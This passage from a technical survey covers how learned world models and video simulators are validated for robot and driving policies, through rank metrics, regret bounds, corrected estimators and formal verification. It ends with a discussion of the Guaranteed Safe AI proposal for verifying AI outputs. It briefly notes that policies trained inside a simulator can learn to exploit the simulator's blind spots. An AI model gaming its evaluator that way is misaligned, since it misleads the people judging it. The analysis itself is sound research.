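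An outcome condition such as "the water is in the blue cup" ignores harmless variation, because it can be true of many different splashes. But the outcome can also be uncertain, for example when the gripper catches only the edge of the fruit. WorldOracle has one recording for each sequence of actions. If the generated video shows a successful grasp and the recording shows a failed one, WorldOracle can't distinguish a success the model invented from a grasp that would have worked on another try. Repeating the same commands on the real robot, with the fruit in the same place, would show which attempts have uncertain outcomes.

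The most complete answer is to score the simulator's distribution of outcomes. The tester generates many rollouts $X$ from each start and compares them with the recording $y$, using a general form of the score for weather ensembles:

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(X, y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X, X')$$

Here $d$ is any suitable distance between outcomes, and $X'$ is another independent rollout from the same start. For the ball, $d$ is 0 if two outcomes are on the same side and 1 otherwise. A simulator that always shows the ball rolling left has an average score of 0.5. One that shows each side half the time scores $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, which is better. Unlike FVD, this score compares each rollout with the recording from the same start, so it would penalize the swapped lifts and misses.

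Comparing generated video with recordings doesn't require repeated takes of the same event if there are enough different events to average over. It does require many rollouts per event, and one recording isn't enough to tell whether the simulator's probabilities are right for that event's starting state. If a particular grasp matters, someone still has to run the real robot several times and compare its success rate with the simulator's.

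## Testing whether decisions made in the simulator hold in the world

A robotics team with eight versions of a policy mainly wants to know which one to put on the robot. A simulator can get many grasps wrong and still identify the best version, provided its errors don't favour some versions over others. World Labs (2026), a company that builds simulated worlds for robots, says of its own system that success rates needn't match exactly, but the simulation must lead to the same decisions as real trials.

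A team tests this by running several policies in the simulator and on the real robot from matching starting states, then comparing the success rates. These runs are usually *closed loop*, meaning that the policy sees a simulated frame, chooses an action, and then sees the frame the simulator generates in response. WorldOracle, by contrast, replays recorded commands regardless of what the simulated scene shows.

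### Correlation and rank violation

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, a program finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real gap among them. It then averages these gaps over the $n$ policies:

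$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator has the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of real trials, and in 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 of simulated ones. The numerator of the correlation is 0.0667 and the two sums of squares in the denominator are 0.1267 and 0.0867, so $r$ is about 0.64. The simulator puts only B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.3. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 0.3 for both B and C, and the MMRV is the mean of these, $0.6/3 = 0.2$.

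A team that picks the top policy gets A and loses nothing. If A is too slow for the robot's computer, the team will pick C over B and lose 30 percentage points.

Neither correlation nor mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) detects a simulator that shrinks the differences between policies' success rates. If three policies have success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the real world and 0.34, 0.5 and 0.66 in the simulator, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, but anyone who relies on its rates will think the worst policy works about a third of the time, when it actually works a tenth of the time.

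### Robot policies inside video models

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would see as it followed a sequence of planned poses (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

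They also edited the first frame to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built the same scenes on a real table. The whole study took more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, real and simulated success across these kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The simulator correctly predicted that success would fall most with a new object and least with a distracting toy. Policies were harder to compare on new objects because they all did badly.

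*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each for eight public policies, using starting images from RoboArena, a real-world benchmark whose environments weren't in the training data. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more trials.

GPT-4o scored these rollouts from 0 to 5, with credit for progress made before a simulator fault, such as an object vanishing from the gripper. A pass-or-fail score would count that fault as the policy's failure. The scale is fairer to the policy, but it requires the judge to distinguish simulator faults from policy errors, and VLMs often misread what happens in a video.

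Smaller studies report a similar range. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983, an MMRV of 0.002 and an average error of 2.4 percentage points. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 from 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 after fine-tuning, with 20 trials per task and rollouts of up to 40 seconds. A real success rate of 50% measured in 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so some of the difference between 0.87 and 0.98 may come from noise in the real trials rather than from the simulators.

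In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what makes a video model good for testing decisions, using 2,989 paired trajectories and entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Human raters gave a rollout 2 or 3 points if it ended as the real one did and 0 or 1 if it didn't, so a video with poor visuals and the right outcome scored higher than a clean one with the wrong outcome. They concluded that following the actions over a long rollout matters more than short-term visual realism. The 324,000 rollouts they report are short segments. A full episode takes 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

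The errors often vary with the strength of the policy. According to *GroundedDream* (2026), world models trained mainly on successful demonstrations overrate weak policies especially. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to the baseline models' predictions puts the success rate of a policy that never succeeds at about 9%, because the models show some failed grasps as completed. *PrimeSim* (2026) found the opposite error in one baseline, which underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points despite a correlation of 0.91. Either error shrinks the predicted gaps between policies. However, all three studies used a physics engine as the reference, so they measure agreement with another simulator, not with the world.

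### What a high correlation guarantees

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much real-world success a team could lose by choosing the policy that scores highest in the simulator. This loss, called *regret*, is the best available policy's real success rate minus the chosen policy's.

With $K$ policies, an MMRV of $v$ and no tie for first place, the regret is at most $Kv/2$. The reason is simple. If the simulator picks the wrong policy, then that policy and the true best one are in the wrong order, and each adds at least the regret to a sum that equals $Kv$. For a correlation, the corresponding limit is

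$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{K(1 - r^2)}{2}}$$

For eight policies and a correlation of 0.989, this formula rules out only losses of more than 30 points. Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven robot papers, and none guarantees that the policy chosen in the simulator will be within five points of the best one in the real world. The highest correlation, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. The MMRV gives a five-point guarantee in 7 of the 48 cases that report it.

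These are worst cases, and actual losses are usually much smaller. The table shows what happens if a team uses the simulator to choose a policy separately for each task. WorldGym and Ctrl-World are learned world models, and SIMPLER is the physics-based simulator whose developers introduced the MMRV. The limits are tighter than those the formulas give because Viola computed them from the published results.

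| Simulator | Correlation | Largest loss the correlation allows | Largest loss the MMRV allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 0.785 | 44.7 points | 7.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Ctrl-World, task success | 0.832 | 29.3 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| SIMPLER, Google robot | 0.941 | 33.5 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| SIMPLER, against AutoEval's real trials | 0.450 | 87.0 | 52.5 | 41.5 |

In the last row, a team would have lost less, 25.5 points, by using the policy with the best real average for every task.

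Ranking policies correctly within each task is not enough to choose one policy for all tasks. Suppose A narrowly beats B on nine tasks and B wins by a wide margin on the tenth. A simulator could get the order right on every task but exaggerate A's narrow wins enough to wrongly give A the higher average. For WorldGym, a perfect MMRV within each task would still allow a loss of 52 points, while the correlation across all tasks rules out any loss. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of real and simulated results, with the number of trials for each figure.

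The number of real trials can limit a test more than the simulator's accuracy does. Viola examined four real experiments that published their trial counts. If each true success rate may lie anywhere in its 95% confidence interval, even a perfect simulator couldn't guarantee a choice within five percentage points of the best in any of them.

### Acting on predictions

Reka's *WorldModelGym* tests a simulator by having a policy rely on it while acting elsewhere. The benchmark supplies a trained policy and keeps it fixed. In the first run, the policy sees the actual environment and earns an average reward $R_1$. In the second, its actions still take effect in that environment, but it sees only the world model's predictions, and it earns $R_2$. The score is the share of the reward that it keeps:

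$$\text{retention} = \frac{R_2}{R_1}$$

If a policy earns 200 points normally and 150 when it sees only predictions, retention is 75%.

This would expose the false lift on the fruit table. Because the simulator's images would show the fruit in the gripper, the policy would move the empty gripper to the bowl and receive no reward. With the real camera images, it might have detected the miss and tried again.

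A partly random environment has many correct futures, so WorldModelGym gives the model the actual observations at fixed intervals to let it follow the one that occurred. Fixing the policy beforehand also prevents a problem with policies trained inside a world model, which can learn to avoid situations the model gets wrong and so make the model look better than it is.

The score depends on having a policy whose actions respond to what it observes. A policy that acts at random keeps all of its reward with any model, so Reka supplies competent policies. The 125 "real" environments are themselves games and simulated control tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. A high score therefore shows that a model can replace another program, which is easier than replacing a physical environment such as a kitchen.

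Few benchmarks test predictions by acting on them. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models. Of these, 113 run a policy and count successes, 43 score the quality of predictions without acting on them, and only four turn a prediction into executed actions and score the result: WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena.

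### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

If a team needs the success rate itself, it can use a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run $n$ trials both on the robot, with results $Y_i$, and in simulation, with results $f_i$. They then run $N$ more trials in simulation only, with results $f'_j$. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real success rate is

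$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 56% of the time on the robot and 68% in simulation. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 70% gives an estimated success rate of 58% on the robot.

This estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, as long as all the starting states are random draws from the situations of interest. A bad simulator makes it less precise:

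$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f')}{N}$$

If simulated and real results are unrelated, $Y - f$ varies more than $Y$ does, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with a physics engine. For one policy, with a correlation of 0.72, using 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16.0 points, equivalent to saving more than 25% of the real trials. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was more than 20%. When the correlation was about −0.05, the simulations gave no benefit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to robot manipulation in simulated copies of real scenes.

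Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a coefficient that gives a weak simulator less influence. With the best coefficient, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(Y)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With 50 paired trials and 1,000 simulations, a $\rho$ of 0.6 makes the real trials worth 76, and a $\rho$ of 0.9 makes them worth 219.

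The $\rho$ in this formula describes individual trials, so the correlations between policy averages reported above can't replace it. A simulator could give every policy exactly the right success rate even if its lifts and misses in individual trials were unrelated to the robot's. The correlation between policy averages would then be 1, but the simulator couldn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

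### Driving simulators and their regulators

Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, reports a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains how the company measures it. Waabi drives a real route, reconstructs the scene digitally, and runs the same version of the driving software in the reconstruction for typically tens of seconds. It then compares the two paths:

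$$\text{realism} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

This tests the right thing, because it compares what the vehicle does, not how the scene looks. But the figure comes from the company's founder and chief executive, who doesn't say how many tests were run or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a score of 99.7% over 20 seconds at 25 metres per second means an average error of 1.5 metres. A truck 2.6 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has only 0.55 metres to spare on each side. Urtasun's five examples, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%, are lane changes and merges, and an average over such drives could hide a large error in a rare emergency.

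Evidence for the newest generative driving simulators is thinner. The Waymo World Model of 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, can generate tornadoes and wandering elephants. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo supports its claim of realism with internal benchmarks and points to fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. The crash record is good evidence about the cars, but neither it nor Waymo's public competition for simulated road users shows that the simulated tornadoes behave like real ones. For Wayve's GAIA-3, a world model from 2025, Choromanski and colleagues cite a demonstration that edited driving scenes can be used to evaluate safety, but the demonstration doesn't show whether a real car would respond the same way.

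Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety agency, told Axios that developers don't test world models enough. She also objected to using simulated data both to build and to validate them.

A UN forum adopted global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The first of the two instruments is UN Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes as uniform provisions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries in a 1998 agreement may then incorporate into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

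The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests, present a safety case and monitor vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The credibility assessment covers the virtual tests. Draft guidance for both instruments explains how to assess a simulation's credibility, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it adds no new obligations.

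Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes an approach based on safety assurance instead of stated performance metrics. A manufacturer that relies on a learned simulator will therefore have to argue that the simulator is accurate enough for the tests in question, and a realism score would not be enough to show this. The company's own average score is weak evidence unless an assessor can examine the individual cases.

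### When agreement doesn't carry over

Simulated results can match real ones on average even when their causes differ. Urtasun gives the example of a car that brakes hard equally often on the road and in simulation. In simulation it brakes because it detects pedestrians who aren't there, and on the road because it mistakes scraps of tyre for obstacles. If an engineer fixes the pedestrian detector, the simulated braking will stop but the real braking will continue. Comparing the two drives scene by scene would reveal the difference.

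New policies are another problem, especially those selected or trained in the simulator. Suppose ten policies are equally good and the simulator's error for each is random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy with the highest score will be overrated by about 15 points on average. With 1,000 such policies, that rises to about 32 points, so the more policies someone searches, the more overrated the winner tends to be. Viola also shows that a 95% guarantee for a new policy of the same kind as those validated can't be informative in every case unless the validation included at least 19 policies. The robot papers compared at most eight. Such a guarantee also wouldn't cover a policy trained to score well in the simulator, because that policy isn't of the same kind.

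Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, found that scoring more candidate actions during planning also makes over-optimism more likely. They propose trusting a decision only if its predicted advantage remains after subtracting a penalty, which grows with the model's error and with how far the planner's actions are from those in the training data. In a simulated pushing task, decisions that passed this test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not indicate which decisions were good.

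Rare accidents are the hardest case to test. Urtasun puts the human rate at about one death per 100 million miles, a distance that would take 1,000 trucks a year to drive. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless truck is no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. Paired trials can't replace those miles. If neither the real nor the simulated vehicle crashes in any of them, the estimator's correction is zero, and the estimated accident rate is the same as the simulator's.

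A simulator can still help find dangers that people then check in reality. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when they staged the scenes with props. A false alarm in such a search wastes only one staged trial, but a danger that the simulator never shows goes untested.

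## Error bounds, formal proof and their limits

Statistically, a robot that completes 300 simulated tasks without touching anyone's hand could still touch a hand in up to 1% of tasks. A mathematical proof can sometimes do better by covering every case in the model, but it doesn't cover cases the model leaves out.

### What 300 passes allow

Suppose the robot fails in a share $p$ of all cases, and each test is an independent random draw from those cases. The probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the tester rejects every $p$ that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

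$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. With 300 passes the limit is 0.99%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 300 million miles for driverless trucks came from it.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, write that if a car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion holds with only 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

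The rule no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the robot fails half the time in dim light and never in good light, and 1% of the test cases are dim. Its failure rate in testing is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. If 40% of its work in winter is in dim light, it then fails 20% of the time, which is twenty times the 1% limit the tester reported.

A tester who knows that no condition will be more than $k$ times as common in use as in testing can raise the limit to $3k/n$. Here $k$ is 40, so the limit becomes 40%, which is correct but not very useful. No such $k$ exists for a condition that never came up in testing, and the tester can't learn anything about that condition from any number of passes.

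Engineers can reach lower failure rates by combining parts. If two detectors each miss at most one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person at most once in a million. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take three million passes, while testing each detector takes about 3,000. The smaller number is enough only if the misses are independent, and fog could blind both detectors at once.

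### From errors per step to wrong decisions

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a bound for proofs that rely on an imperfect simulator. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the simulator for $n$ steps, and at each step the simulator is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever happened before. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

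$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If a simulator has an independent probability $\epsilon$ of error at each step, the probability of $n$ steps without an error is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is only 0.37, and a robot that makes 20 decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Raising the probability to 0.99 requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00001. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 independent steps without an error.

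The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error as catastrophic. It also requires a definition of a wrong step. No video model predicts every pixel exactly, so a step has to count as wrong only when the real next state falls outside the range the simulator allows.

The *simulation lemma* turns errors in a model into errors in a policy's predicted reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps ahead, and its total reward, or value $V$, is at most 100. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, or share of misplaced probability, between the simulated and real next states, for any state and action. If the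 simulator gets the rewards themselves right, one form of the lemma is

$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The horizon is squared in the error bound because the simulation can go wrong at any of about 100 steps, and each mistake can affect all the rewards after it. A mistake in a reward affects only that reward, so reward errors are multiplied by the horizon once.

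For $\epsilon = 0.001$ the limit is 9.9 points out of 100. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is 990, which is absurd, since no policy can earn more than 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) removes this slack with a bound that grows more slowly than $\epsilon$. One can get a bound of this kind by using the probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$ that the simulation has gone wrong by step $t$:

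$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right) = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))}$$

This gives 9.0 and 90.8 points.

If every simulated value is within $G$ of the true value, the policy with the highest simulated value is at most $2G$ worse than the best policy, because the best policy may look $G$ worse than it is and the chosen one $G$ better. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses this argument and splits the error in each value into two parts. Response error arises when the simulator predicts the wrong result for an action in a situation that really occurs. State displacement arises when the simulated situation no longer matches the real one. In the fruit table example, much of the error after the false lift comes from displacement, because the simulator keeps predicting as if the hand held fruit.

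The lemma's weak point is that $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states and actions, which no test set can measure. The survey's second version of the lemma uses the average error on the training data, which can be measured, and adds a term for how far the policy's choices differ from those in the data. The bound is therefore loosest for policies that try something new. Total variation also heavily penalizes small errors in continuous quantities. A simulator that always puts the fruit one millimetre from its true position has an $\epsilon$ of 1, so this form of the lemma suits models with a limited number of distinct states better than it suits video.

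### Proving a property for every input

A verification tool calculates what a network can output over a whole set of inputs, so it doesn't need to sample. Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2 and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is *sound*, meaning that it leaves out no possible output. It is also wider than the real range of 0 to 1, because the calculation treats the two terms as independent even though both depend on the same $x$. If the tool treats inputs below and above 1 separately, the bound shrinks to between 0 and 2, and further splits tighten it.

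Splitting becomes impossible with images, because halving each pixel's range in an image of only 128 pixels gives $2^{128}$ pieces. Images also have no obvious input set, since nobody can define "every image that contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed an answer to the second problem, which is to put the simulator inside the statement to be proved:

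$$\text{for every } s \in S: \quad \Phi\big(s, f(g(s))\big)$$

Here $s$ is a simulator setting, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather. The simulator $g$ draws the image, the network $f$ responds to it, and $\Phi$ defines a correct response. The specification therefore counts as a pedestrian anything the simulator draws as one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest proving once that a perception network recovers $s$ from the image to within a tolerance, and checking each country's traffic rules separately. Their example uses tiny black-and-white images in which a white pixel is an obstacle, and they left realistic simulators to later work.

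### A generative model in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used a learned image generator as $g$. The controller steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing.

1. They collected 10,000 runway images from the flight simulator X-Plane and reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The originals were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).
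2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from the training images. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for all other variation. A smaller network then learned to imitate the generator, because verification tools couldn't handle the original.
3. They connected this network to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
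4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and for each cell computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
5. From these angles they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

Suppose the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and is in a cell that covers positions from 2.0 to 2.2 metres right of the centre line and headings from 1 to 2 degrees to the right of the line's direction. One second later it is between $2.0 + 5\sin 1^\circ = 2.09$ and $2.2 + 5\sin 2^\circ = 2.37$ metres right of the line. Cells are 0.2 metres wide, so it is in the same range of positions or the next one to the right.

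This list of reachable cells includes every real movement and some impossible ones. It allows the aircraft to stay between 2.0 and 2.2 metres forever, although a real aircraft on that heading would leave within three seconds. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, then no real path does, while a chain that does lead off may be a false alarm. A simplified model with this property is a *sound abstraction*. If $\alpha(x)$ is the cell that contains state $x$, $f(x)$ the true next state and $F$ the set of next cells that the abstraction allows, the requirement is

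$$\alpha(f(x)) \in F(\alpha(x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. It reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight.

The proof covers every image that the generator can produce and no others. Katz and colleagues narrowed this set further because the generator produced faulty images near the ends of its range. To see how much the set misses, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. The distances were mostly small, but the proof strictly applies only where the distance is zero. It would cover more images if every pixel could vary slightly around its generated value, which Katz and colleagues list as future work. The training images also came from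 a flight simulator and covered only 200 metres of one runway.

The newest results are for emergency braking. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced the GAN's unlabelled variation with physical quantities such as lighting, so that a tester can say which conditions a proof covers. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second, and sees images of 32 by 32 pixels. The grid has 10,000 cells of distance and speed:

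| Camera model and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The earlier method comes from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The program had so far reached only three of the undecided cells in the last row.

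A third of the cells contain a crash, and most of these crashes must come from starts too close to the obstacle for any controller to stop in time. Such starts make up about 32% of the whole grid, because the car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s² and needs 57 metres to stop from top speed.

The world model in the last row has 29,000 parameters. Wan2.2-14B, one of the video generators in the Principia tests, has nearly half a million times as many. In ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with a simple perception network that estimates distance, and 10 with the larger attention-based network from the original benchmark, whose distance errors were less than half as big. The colour results are for the simple network, so the proof covers a car with less accurate distance estimates than the benchmark's own.

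Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. The training images came from CARLA, a driving simulator, so two gaps separate the proof from a real car, one between the model and CARLA and another between CARLA and real driving.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. In their scheme, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

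They sort world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- **Level 0:** there is no explicit world model.
- **Level 1:** the world model is a trained black-box simulator. The video generators and robot world models in the earlier sections belong here.
- **Level 2:** a trained network generates causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature.
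- **Level 3:** human experts have fully audited the causal models.
- **Level 4:** a formal proof shows that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** no world model is necessary, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

One system can mix levels, for example by using a stricter model for its machinery than for the people around it. Specifications have a separate scale from 0 to 7. A plain-language requirement interpreted by a black-box AI, as with the VLM judges, is at Level 2. A logical formula whose terms get their meaning from neural networks, as in NeuS-V, is at Level 4.

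An abstraction at Level 4 can be very simple. Suppose a 100-watt heater runs for ten minutes in one kilogram of water. It supplies 60,000 joules, which can raise the average temperature by at most 14.3 degrees, so water that starts below 30 °C ends below 45 °C on average. This follows from conservation of energy, however the water swirls. The abstraction leaves out the swirls, which a video simulator has to draw, so it can't predict how hot the water is right next to the heater.

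### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have made the most detailed cases against the proposal. Dickson wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Nora Ammann, who directs a research programme based on the proposal, answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

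Dickson mainly argues that proofs are about symbols. Engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" doesn't predict the exact temperature, but it is enough if 50 is the safety limit.

The heater example shows that such claims are possible, but that they rest on assumptions about the world. If someone puts the container on a stove, energy is still conserved, but the assumption that the heater is the only source of heat is false. No proof can establish that assumption, so somebody has to keep checking the container's surroundings. Dickson is therefore right about the last link between model and world, and Ammann is right that a conservative claim makes this link much easier to support.

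A conservative model can be correct but too vague to be useful. A sound model of the fruit table might predict only that the fruit will either rise or stay where it is. That is never wrong but doesn't help in choosing a grasp, although the same model might still be enough to prove that the arm stays away from a person's chair. Similarly, the street model in which any pedestrian might step out at any moment was correct, but it left the car unable to move. A commenter under Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. This is too strong as a general statement, given the heater and the runway cells, but nobody has yet shown it to be wrong for kitchens, cloth and crowds, where people most want learned simulators.

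Dickson also argues that a proof needs detailed measurements of the starting state, which nobody has for most threats that matter. Ammann answers that bounds on the starting state are often enough. One thermometer gives a tight enough bound for the heater. If the camera locates the fruit only to within two centimetres and the grasp needs one, the result should be "unknown". Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of Dickson's point, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

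In Ammann's biological example, one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Such a test would wrongly reject some gene therapies, which is acceptable, but it needs a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable model of how they bind. Hatfield-Dodds said that provably safe DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The number is rhetorical, and AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2024, but that progress doesn't supply the missing biological measurements.

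His first objection is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers may not apply to the actual program. The braking results support the point about size, and rounding errors made small disturbances grow in two of the weather models. The usual reply is that the verifier checks the AI's outputs and can ignore its weights. That works if the world model is small or readable. But if the world model is itself a video network, the verifier has to analyse its billions of weights too, so the objection is strongest at Level 1.

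Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the possible dangers directly and ask why each would or wouldn't occur. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer when the model is a page of equations, which an expert can read and dispute. With a learned simulator, the explicit assumption is that the network predicts correctly. The tester can't confirm that by reading the weights and still has to check the predictions against recordings and real trials.

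The British research agency ARIA, which runs the largest programme built on the idea, had set aside £18 million to adapt machine-learning models for it. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the agency has moved this money to tools for modelling and proof, and that the first applications are in cybersecurity. She also considers it less likely that countries will soon agree to deploy powerful AI only behind such a verifier. In an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA (2025) attributes the programme's change of direction to the unexpectedly fast progress of general AI models.

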